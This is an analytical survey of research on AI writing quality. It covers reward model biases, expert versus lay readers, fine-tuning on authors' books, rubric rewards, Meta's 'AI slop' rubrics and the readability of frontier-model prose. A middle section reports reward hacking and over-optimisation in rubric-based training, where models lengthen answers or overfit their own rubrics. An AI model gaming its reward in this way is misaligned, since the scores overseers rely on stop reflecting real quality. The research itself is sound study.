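Existing reward models did much worse on items where a human wrote the preferred story and AI wrote the others. Training a chatbot on their scores would push it away from human writing. The new models did better on these items, but they may have learned to recognise human authorship instead of quality. About 30,000 of their training pairs consisted of a human story and an AI rewrite that the researchers had deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending.

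A second experiment avoids this problem because one chatbot wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 premises. People then ranked them. When the new models and an existing reward model each picked the best story, the new models' choice ranked lower in fewer than 30% of cases. Training on stories had given them some ability to recognise better fiction, even when an AI wrote it. But more than half of the training labels came from an AI judge, so the experiment can't show how much the human stories contributed.

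### Expert and lay readers

Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon led an experiment, reported in two papers, that compared AI writing with the work of trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports majority votes by 28 experts and 131 lay readers, along with interviews with 21 of the experts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025, since revised and enlarged) analyses 10,920 individual judgments by the same experts and 516 lay readers.

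Nearly all the experts had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for creative writers in the United States. Several had publishing contracts or had won major fellowships. The lay readers were university graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited online.

The experts also wrote the human texts. Three of them imitated each of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, which produced 150 texts of 200 to 450 words. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage to recreate in that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions and wrote 50 texts each. Readers, none of whom judged their own work, then saw a human text and an AI text side by side and chose the better written one, without being told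 that either might be by AI. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the text closer to its style.

The two texts in each pair are plain narrative prose, cover the same events and have a set length. This controls surface features better than WritingPreferenceBench does, although the texts could still differ in tone and ornament.

When judging quality, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers preferred it in 44.0%. These figures are based on majority votes, which can be more one-sided than individual readers' choices. The odds ratios in the revised paper imply that an individual expert chose the human text about 73% of the time.

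The experts also agreed with each other much more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, experts scored 0.41 on quality and lay readers 0.08. So most of the variation among lay readers behaves like noise. Averaging their choices leaves a modest shared preference for the AI text, which they chose in 50% to 62% of quality comparisons, depending on the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 *New York Times* quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

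A reward model would therefore learn to score the AI texts higher if trained on many lay judgments, and lower if trained on the experts' judgments.

The readers' written reasons suggest where the difference comes from. Lay readers often praised a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts gave longer reasons, averaging 126 words to lay readers' 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, specific images and what a passage left unsaid, and they marked texts down for explaining what the scene had already made clear.

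Treating the lay preference as a bias assumes that the experts are right. A reader who wants a clear story has not made a mistake, and most people who buy novels do not have an MFA. Still, a developer who wants a model to write fiction that experts admire cannot train it to do so with lay readers' labels, however carefully the developer controls for length.

### Training on an author's books

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers changed how the model had learned to write. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they continued its training on new examples, and made a separate version for each of 30 living authors:

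1. They bought the author's books as e-books and divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage.
3. They trained the model to produce the original passage from its description, the author's name and a word count.
4. They left out the passage that the writers had to recreate, and checked that the model's texts did not copy the author's books word for word.

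This procedure uses no ratings. Training raises the probability of each word the author chose, so a 400-word passage provides an example to learn from at every word. A preference label records only which of two whole texts a rater preferred, not which sentence decided it.

Each of the 30 models wrote one text. Readers compared it with the three human texts for the same author, making 90 pairs in total. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority preferred the AI text.

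| Question and method | Experts | Lay readers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting only | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 |
| Style, prompting only | 28.0% | 47.3% | 19.3 |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 81.1% | 80.0% | 1.1 |

Experts' preference on quality shifted by 45 points and reversed. The gap between experts and lay readers narrowed considerably, but whether it closed is less certain. With 90 pairs, Chakrabarty and Dhillon could not distinguish the 6.7-point gap from zero. In the larger set of individual judgments, however, experts chose the fine-tuned text on quality 58% of the time and lay readers 70%, a difference well beyond chance.

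The experts' preference for the fine-tuned texts is also fairly small, at 58%, with an interval of about 52% to 63%. It is based on only 30 AI texts. The result on style is much stronger, at 74%, so there is clearer evidence that training on an author's books taught the model to sound like the author than that it taught the model to write well.

Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to prefer the prompted texts that Pangram rated as less likely to be machine-made. In a statistical analysis, clichés accounted for 16.4% of this relationship, and clichés and two other measures of style together accounted for 25.4%. Penalising clichés in a reward might therefore regain some of the experts' approval, but most of what they disliked was not captured by the three features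 the researchers measured. Training on books changed those other features too, and nobody had to identify them first.

### Examples instead of ratings

GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, and experts still preferred human writing to what it produced when prompted. After further training on a few books, the same model wrote short passages that experts slightly preferred to those of trained writers. The model was therefore capable of the task, and the problem came from what it had learned in its earlier training. The extra training and 100,000 words of output together cost a median of $81 per author.

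This is the clearest case so far of the difference between removing a false signal and supplying a missing one. Style control and the reward model repairs remove an influence that researchers have identified, but they cannot teach a model which details a good novelist would leave out of a scene. The books contained that information, while a reward model that scores 52.7% on creative writing has almost none of it once its bias toward length is removed.

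The experiment does not prove that ratings caused the poor writing. The fine-tuned models were given on average 583 times as much text by the author as the prompted ones, which may explain some of the improvement. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have needed to prompt a model that had never had preference training or train one on the experts' preferences, and they did neither. The prompted texts also came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30.

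It also does not show that ratings could not have worked. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B predicted trained raters' choices well, and Xia and colleagues' model picked better stories after training on pairs. Both results suggest that someone could build a much better reward for fiction than the standard ones.

The 450-word passages can show voice, but not the ability to sustain a plot or develop a character over 300 pages. The summary also told both the writers and the models what should happen, so neither had to invent a story. Short extracts may also favour smooth prose. After learning which texts were by AI, one expert said that people sometimes respond to what seems polished at first glance, especially in short pieces without context. Another worried about having looked mainly for readability.

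Imitation is also an unusual test for a writer. The human writers received $75 each to write in another author's style, while the model had trained on nearly everything that author had published. The result does not show that readers would prefer the model's work to stories the same writers had written in their own voices, or that the model writes as well as the authors it imitated. The researchers left the authors' own writing out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised it or looked it up.

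Chakrabarty and colleagues, including Columbia Law School professor Jane Ginsburg, also use their results to argue that training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use under American copyright law. That argument is stronger if readers accept the imitations as substitutes. However, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data, which limits how far the legal argument could have shaped the findings.

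### How far imitation can go

People who hold the ceiling view can accept all of this and reply that imitation also has a limit. A model trained on novels learns to write like the novelists but gets no information about how to write better than they do.

The training objective makes the point precisely. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log P(next word), where P is the probability that the model gives to the word the author actually wrote. That average equals

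H(author) + KL(author, model)

The first term measures how unpredictable the author's own choices are, and training cannot change it. The second is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between the author and the model. It reaches zero when the model gives every continuation the same probability as the author would, and the model then has nothing more to learn from training. The objective penalizes the model for giving a sentence more probability than the author would, even if that sentence is better than the author's.

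Imitation helped AlphaGo only up to a point. The program first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, which made it a good player but not a champion. It surpassed those players by playing against itself and learning from wins, but a novel has no equivalent of a win for a model to learn from.

The experiment is consistent with this limit. The models learned from prize-winning authors and slightly outdid MFA writers who were imitating the same authors, but they may still have fallen short of the authors themselves.

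The limit hardly matters for many purposes. A chatbot that wrote as well as its best examples would be much better than the models that experts rejected in 82.7% of pairs, and there are many good novels to train on. The limit matters more for work that few people have done well or that nobody has written down. Some of the experts thought it would also matter for literature, because they value writing for new insight and doubted that a model trained on past books could extend the field.

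A model trained by imitation can still exceed the average quality of its examples if someone selects among its outputs. An author's work varies in quality, and a faithful imitation of it will too. The best of 16 passages would be better than the average one, and training on the selected passages could raise the model's typical output to that level. But the result again depends on how well whoever selects the passages can tell good writing from excellent writing.

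The experts' agreement on quality rose from 0.41 for the prompted texts to 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, even though the AI texts had improved and lost most of their obvious faults. This offers some hope, because agreement should have fallen if trained readers had reached the limit of what they could distinguish. The experts might still have agreed because they share a taste, rather than because they judge quality accurately. Several of them said that MFA programmes push students towards similar writing, and one said that many students arrive having read the same books. Agreement among lay readers rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, so a developer who wanted to select among good imitations would need experts, or a judge that had learned from them.

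## Expert rubrics and the claim to have solved "AI slop"

A training run like the one by Baldo and colleagues produces about 100,000 texts, far too many for experts to read. A rubric reward avoids this problem because the experts write their criteria only once.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Suppose a developer wants a model to summarise an engineers' report on a town's bridge. Training on a rubric reward then works like this:

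1. An expert, or an AI model working from an expert's material, writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight.
2. The model in training writes several summaries.
3. An AI judge reads each summary and answers yes or no to each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the summary meets and divides by the total.
5. Training makes the summaries that score above their group's average more probable.

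In this example, summary A is two plain sentences. Summary B fills a page. Summary C also fills a page, with headings and bold type, but never mentions that the bridge has to close.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the bridge must close by March | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the cost of the repair | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names the diversion route | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
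| Makes no claim that is not in the report | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Someone comparing the three at a glance might choose C for its presentation. The rubric gives no points for headings, so C comes last.

Researchers therefore expected rubrics to resist length and style bias. A preference label records which summary won but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward the headings. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues make the best-known case for rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026). They argue that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit length, formatting and the habits of particular raters, and that a checklist of separate goals keeps the score closer to what experts intended.

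In the main experiment, the baseline model trained on a single overall grade from an AI judge. It scored 0.249 on a 1,000-question version of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Scale AI, which developed the rubric method, reported that the best rubric version scored 0.319, an improvement of 28%. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score, instead of a program adding up the weights. Rubrics also did at least as well as a reward based on expert-written reference answers.

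HealthBench is only partly independent of rubric-based rewards, because it also uses an AI judge to check answers against a list of criteria. If rubrics have a general weakness, a model could learn to exploit it in training and then use it to score higher on HealthBench.

### Longer answers meet more criteria

The bridge example has such a weakness. Summary B includes a claim that is not in the report, yet it scores higher than A because naming the diversion route earns two points and avoiding invented claims earns one.

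Most rubric criteria ask for something to be present, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error. A 10-sentence summary then has an 82% chance of containing no errors, and a 30-sentence one has a 55% chance. If a yes-or-no criterion for avoiding errors has a weight of 1, the extra 20 sentences lower the expected score on it by 0.27 points. They still raise the expected total if they have at least a 14% chance of meeting one more two-point criterion. Errors after the first don't lower the score further, because the criterion is yes-or-no.

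In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew, as expected, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over one training run as they met more of the criteria that require something to be present. Across 4,000 answers from eight stages of training, meeting those criteria was strongly correlated with length, while meeting the criteria that require something to be absent had essentially no relationship with it. On HealthBench, answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The paper presents the link between length and meeting criteria only as a correlation. Some of the added length may also have been useful, since a medical answer that covers more of what a physician wanted is sometimes better.

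One remedy is to change the weights. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has an AI model raise the weight of each criterion that guards against a fault, until an answer that fails it loses at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more of the other criteria. If the last criterion in the bridge example is worth three points instead of one, A scores 10 out of 12 and B scores 9 out of 12. The model may give a criterion that guards against false or unsafe statements several times the highest weight on the original list. Like the repair to medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this remedy uses information that the rubric already contained.

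### Fixed rubrics wear out

Even with better weights, a rubric is still a fixed target. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, reported in September 2026 that training on rubrics can also end in over-optimisation. Its remedy, rubric dropout, takes one line of code and adds almost no overhead. The name comes from dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a neural network at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Rubric dropout presumably ignores randomly chosen criteria. That would not correct bad weights, because if every criterion is equally likely to be left out of a weighted sum, every answer's average total shrinks by the same proportion and B still beats A on average. Any benefit would have to come from making the score harder to exploit.

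A rubric curriculum deliberately changes the scoring criteria during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, its training score climbed almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model stalled at roughly 55% to 65%. Their method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the rest equally. The judge compares stories in pairs instead of grading them individually, so a story that beats five of the seven others in its group on a criterion scores 5/7 on it.

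| Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Score on a second writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0 |
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Rubric curriculum | 73.9% | 80.9 |

With the curriculum, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps and its output stayed more varied. But GPT-5.2 judged the comparisons behind the win rates, and it did little better than chance at predicting trained raters' choices on WritingPreferenceBench. On the second benchmark, the curriculum led a fixed rubric by only 0.6 points. The best evidence for the curriculum is that people preferred its model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

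The judge throughout was a frozen copy of the untrained model, so the criteria were the only new information about good writing. Motwani and colleagues explain the improvement by a gap between the model's ability to write and its ability to judge, which Karpathy described with his poem about paperclips. They had the model write several stories and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. As judged by GPT-5.2, the picks improved as the number of stories grew, and improved more for a larger model. This favours the fixable view, since ordinary training had left some of the model's own judgment unused. It is unclear how far the improvement can go, because a model with 4 billion parameters starts far below a good writer.

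Experts can also supply new information during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use a language model with expert feedback in its prompt as a substitute for expert judgment. They train against this substitute and stop when over-optimisation sets in. They then collect new comments from experts on a small number of outputs, update the substitute and start again. This is close to the repeated updating that Gao and colleagues recommended, but with written comments instead of preference labels.

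### Judges that prefer the machine

All these methods depend on an AI judge that can recognize good writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that language models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. In response, the researchers used experts' edits to AI text to help build reward models. They defined good writing as free of overused words, clichés, needless ornament and a sugary tone, but a text can avoid all of these and still be dull.

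"AI slop" is the popular name for fluent, low-quality machine writing. In a September 2026 blog post, Meta claimed to have solved it, and Li and colleagues gave the details in October. They took published computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write the missing section. The same two models then compared the new sections with the originals, reading each pair in both orders.

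The AI judges preferred the AI section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The AI section scored higher every time under a rubric generated by GPT-5.6. The rubric listed the claims, methods and results that the section should convey, so an introduction gained points for covering the whole paper, and the human author's lost points for leaving things out.

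The task removed the familiar length bias by setting a word count close to the original's, and the judges still preferred the models' sections, so length was not the main cause. Without that limit, the models had written sections up to two or three times as long, which tended to raise their rubric scores.

Calling this a failure assumes that the human-written sections were better, but Li and colleagues did not have people compare them. The assumption is reasonable for well-chosen papers, but it has less support than in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, where experts read both texts.

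### Fitting a rubric to expert text

The repair uses expert writing as the standard, so it needs no new ratings. For each paper, an AI model reads everything except the missing section and writes a rubric for that section. A general set of instructions tells it what kind of criteria to write, and the researchers improve those instructions by trial and error. A judge scores the expert's section and a model's section with the resulting rubrics, which gives

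gap = average score of expert sections − average score of model sections

Another AI model receives the instructions, the gap and the cases where the expert lost, and proposes a revision. The revision has to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The instructions also have a maximum length, so the model can't just keep adding requirements.

Li and colleagues first ran seven rounds of this process on 52 sections from 13 papers. On the five papers held back for checking, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the experts' sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. The new criteria rewarded sections that kept to their own purpose, were selective about detail and ended when they were done. The criteria also worked with a judge model from another company, so their success did not depend on one particular model.

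This is good evidence for the fixable view's claim that judges do badly when asked a bad question. The AI judges could distinguish selecting material from covering everything, but by default they marked the expert down for being selective. The published sections supplied the missing instruction. Fine-tuning on books also draws on published writing, but a rubric states the lessons in words that people can read and dispute.

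The rubrics may partly be detecting human authorship. Li and colleagues tested this by sorting papers by the quality of their writing. Human sections scored higher than GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the best papers, 0.95 in the middling ones and 0.37 in the weakest. The gap should shrink in this way if the rubrics measure quality. But human sections scored higher even in the weakest papers, which could mean either that GPT-5.6 writes worse or that the rubrics give some credit for sounding human.

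A fitted rubric also needs a judge that can apply it. Using the fitted rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, Qwen3.5-27B still scored AI text above human text, while stronger judges did not.

### Training the writer

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B itself on these rubrics, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They used 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round of training, they fitted a second set of rubrics to the faults that remained and trained again. They fitted a third set to the resulting model and used it only for testing. The table gives GPT-5.6's scores, scaled so that the human sections score 10.

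| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round looks like over-optimisation. The model scored higher than the human authors on the rubrics it trained on, but its score dropped by a third on the second set of rubrics and did not improve on the third. The second round reversed that drop and brought a real gain on the third set, from 8.4 to 9.6.

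Li and colleagues rank writers by their worst score, which puts their model first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. That lead comes from the first set of rubrics, which their model, unlike Claude, was trained on. The two tie on the third set. Because those rubrics target the trained model's weaknesses, a tie is a good result for their much smaller model.

Eight of the ten AI writers tested, including the untrained Qwen, score higher than the human authors on the second set of rubrics. That set was fitted to separate experts from one model, and it does not separate them from the others. Rubrics of this kind may be closer to a list of one model's current faults, like the penalties Dynalize generates during training, than to a general description of expert writing.

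The results in other genres were uneven. For stories, the model continued excerpts from public-domain books, using rubrics fitted to prize-winning authors. One round raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, one round raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a training judge too weak to tell good articles from poor ones.

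The stories also changed in ways that the rubric did not register.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Untrained | Rubric reward | Rubric and style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone doubled the length of the model's sentences, making them more than 50% longer than the human authors'. This may be an example of bias substitution, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues can affect rubric scores as well as reward models. Li and colleagues added a small program that measures surface features such as sentence length and rewards the model for staying close to the human text. This brought most of the features closer to the human text without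 lowering the rubric score, so the model had not needed the long sentences to score 8.2. The correction worked as we would expect if the bias is fixable, but someone first had to decide which features to measure.

### Thirty-eight judgments

Jason Weston, a senior researcher on the project, announced the September post on X with the words "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report published the same day, noted that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgments.

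The October paper confirms the number. In 18 of the judgments, the researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers, and they preferred the trained Qwen's version to the untrained one's 16 times. The other 20 judgments compared story continuations, and the trained model won 19. Li and colleagues describe the story comparison as a small preliminary study by the authors, which suggests that they judged the stories too.

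These results are unlikely to be luck. If the judgments are independent, 16 wins out of 18 is compatible with a true win rate of 65% to 99%, and 19 out of 20 with a rate of 75% to almost 100%. The trained model very probably writes better than the untrained one, at least in these readers' judgment.

The choice of readers matters more. The researchers were experts on their own papers, and they did not know which model had written which version. But they had designed a reward for selective, focused sections, so they could probably guess which version came from the model trained on it, and they would tend to value the qualities they had chosen to reward. Neither study used outside readers, such as the MFA-trained writers who judged Chakrabarty and Dhillon's texts. Novaknown noted that nobody outside Meta had yet tested the method.

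Both studies also made an easy comparison, between the trained model and the mid-sized model it started from. That earlier model crammed whole papers into their introductions and filled stories with stock similes, such as air that hung over a table "like a warm cloth". No person compared the trained model with Claude, GPT-5.6 or the expert originals. Every claim that it rivals those writers rests on an AI judge applying Meta's own rubrics.

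The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Weston's, namely that a reward fitted to expert text can remove several obvious faults from a mid-sized model's writing. Solving the problem would at least require independent readers to rate the model's work about as highly as the experts', and the 4.0 for Wikipedia articles makes that unlikely for one of the three genres. The paper is more cautious than the announcement and says that the rubrics may still favour Meta's model and do not yet fully capture expert quality.

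### Above expert level

Li and colleagues accept part of the ceiling view. They write that rewards learned from preferences are "bounded by the raters that produce them", and that non-experts cannot certify expert writing, let alone anything better. But they also hold that ordinary reinforcement learning could produce superhuman writing if the reward were right. Expert text raises the bound because it reflects distinctions that ordinary raters miss.

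However, their procedure has the same limit as imitation, because it stops when the researchers can find no rubric that scores the experts above the model. The gap in scores can also close earlier, when the judge can no longer detect a difference that an expert reader would notice.

If the model wrote better than the experts, refitting would favor criteria on which the experts still scored higher, and training on those criteria would pull the model back toward the experts' writing. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement applies here almost unchanged, except that a published text takes the place of the rater.

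A developer could stop refitting at that point and keep training on the last rubric, which can keep awarding points beyond the human score. The trained Qwen passed the human score on the first rubrics, with 11.3. This doesn't show that it wrote better than the authors, because it had already reached 11.0 on those rubrics when it was doing worse than an untrained model on the second set.

The comparison of strong and weak papers is a better defense of the view that the bias is fixable. A rubric that ranks good human writing above poor human writing may also be able to recognize writing better than the best examples it was fitted to. Li and colleagues have not tested this. A test would need readers who can reliably choose between an excellent section and a better one, and they could no longer use the published original to determine which was better.

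## Frontier models on tasks without a checker, 2025–2026

The last test of the two views is whether the strongest models have levelled off on tasks that only people can judge. The time since early 2025 is a good period for this test because models improved quickly on checkable tasks.

### Mathematics as a yardstick

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025. The best score was then about 5%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro later that year. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to OpenAI figures that the software company Vellum reprinted. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

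Epoch corrected faulty problems between the first and last scores, so the two come from somewhat different tests. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if half the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best score on the rest in July 2025 would have been only about 10%.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch used in 2025, along with their solutions. GPT-5 Pro showed no sign of benefiting from this access. Over two runs, it solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had withheld and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Astra's score means it failed at most about one problem, so if the corrected set has a similar split, Astra must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too.

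### The record on prose

In January 2026, someone at a developer event asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected one thing for another. He hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025 and promoted partly for its writing.

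Altman was responding to users' complaints. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* comes closer to a measurement, with professional writers judging models on creative, business and everyday writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads the leaderboard with 1118 points and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash is second with 1075, so OpenAI holds neither of the top two places. If the points work as they do on Chatbot Arena, the 43-point gap means the judges would prefer Fable's text to Gemini's about 56% of the time.

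The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. Surge AI argues that quick votes favour confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrasing, whereas coherence and restraint take longer to judge. In one of its example stories, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Careful readers can catch this mistake, which suggests that human judgment still contains information that quick votes miss. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if developers believe this. Its scores are also relative, so they measure which writing the judges preferred but not how good it was.

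Blind comparisons with human writing are more direct evidence, though for an easier task. In the *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, readers slightly preferred the AI passages overall and split evenly on an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. The quiz covered five genres, which SmarterX lists as literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. *Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 was given each human excerpt and wrote its own version. Rewriting a passage that a good novelist has already planned is much easier than writing the novel, and the readers were members of the public.

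Experienced readers sometimes react very differently from AI judges. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, the academic Andrew Maynard describes a paper that Claude Fable 5 wrote by extending his work. He was impressed by its contribution but found it hard to read, even though he knew the subject very well. He edited it line by line and thought he had improved it, but Fable and several other AI models judged his version far worse. This is one paper and one reader, who was judging his own edits. Still, the models' verdict matches Li and colleagues' finding that AI judges tend to prefer AI-written sections of papers to the published originals. A developer who relied on such judges might not notice that a model's writing had become tiring to read.

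### Sentences that are hard to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tried to identify what makes recent AI prose tiring. They chose constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading, then counted them in text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6, and the other five were small open models. The examples below come from the models' answers.

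| Construction | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause with its own subject and no "that" | "one of the best genres you could pick" | The reader has to notice where the clause begins |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Thing doing what only a living being does | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The verb doesn't fit its subject literally |
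| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun modifies which |
| Long gap between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to remember "cat" until "is" |
| Rare word sequence | "verified red against the original" | The next word is hard to predict |

The models held 120 conversations about everyday topics, with another AI model playing the user. The nine larger ones also worked through 45 coding sessions. All 14 models wrote essays on school assignments, 980 in total. Software parsed the sentences and found most of the constructions. An automatic classifier made the final decision about unusual verbs and subjects.

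Clark and colleagues compared the results with human text of roughly the same kind: film and television subtitles for conversation, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. They also used a translation model to translate each AI sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after this, the original model probably had a plainer way to say the same thing.

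All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. Most also had longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". Nearly all the differences from the translated versions were in the same direction. The effects were smaller in the essays, perhaps because each essay was a single reply, whereas conversations and coding sessions ran to a dozen turns.

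Neither comparison is ideal. Machine translation makes any distinctive writer more ordinary, so a novelist's sentences would probably lose some of these constructions too. Film dialogue rarely covers subjects like the Austin property market, which one of the chatbots explained, and schoolchildren's writing is a modest standard for prose. Personification is also a normal literary device. The most important limitation is that Clark and colleagues counted constructions but did not time readers or test their comprehension. They show that AI prose contains more of the constructions that usually slow readers down, but not how much those constructions slow readers in this case.

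### Whether pressure for brevity is to blame

Clark and colleagues think the cause is training on verifiable tasks. A model that solves long coding or mathematics problems is rewarded for the right answer, even if nobody could follow its prose. It can also hold only a limited amount of text in memory, so packing more meaning into fewer words helps. Dropping "that", turning nouns into verbs and stacking nouns all save words.

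The Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes at several stages of training, fit this explanation. The differences from the translated text were small in the base model and larger after it had learned to follow instructions. After training for reasoning, they were as large as in the frontier models. But these stages differ in several ways besides pressure for brevity.

Clark and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by training a small Qwen model, with a penalty for length, to turn structured records of events into sentences. People include or omit an optional "that" depending on context, but the model left it out more than 98% of the time when there was no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, however small the length penalty was. The omission spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated kinds of construction, and to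 that one only in the runs without a KL penalty. So a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but the experiment can't show that one produced the style of Claude or GPT-5.6.

Users' complaints also make it harder to believe that models simply became briefer. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected a week of Reddit posts in which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT said that the models had become wordier and buried one-line answers under jargon. This is weak evidence, since The AI Downside exists to document AI's faults and angry users post more than contented ones. The answers could also be too long and still consist of compressed sentences. A length penalty on everything a model writes should have shortened its answers, but a penalty applied only to coding might leave long answers elsewhere, written in a style the model had picked up from code.

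Preference training could also explain the dense style. Clark and colleagues discount this explanation because human raters usually reward longer answers, not compressed ones. But Surge AI lists punchy phrasing among the things people reward when they vote quickly, and "eating its own tail" fits that description. If so, the dense style would be another product of rating bias.

The present evidence doesn't settle the question. A developer could test it by training copies of one base model on preferences alone, on verifiable tasks alone, and on verifiable tasks with a length penalty, then counting the same constructions in each copy's writing. If only the copy trained with the penalty wrote densely, the pressure to be brief would be the cause, and the style would be a surface fault that developers had introduced.

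Whatever the cause, the style seems to be reversible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the uncertainty intervals did not overlap. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes that readability is a training choice. That is plausible, but the counts don't show what Anthropic changed or whether it was aiming at readability. Text with fewer awkward constructions can still be dull or wrong, so the lower scores are clearer evidence that developers can remove a surface fault than that they can produce better writing.

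### Research without an answer key

AI research includes tasks with and without a checker. Running an experiment on rented processors is largely checkable, since the code either works or doesn't, but deciding which experiment would answer a question requires judgment.

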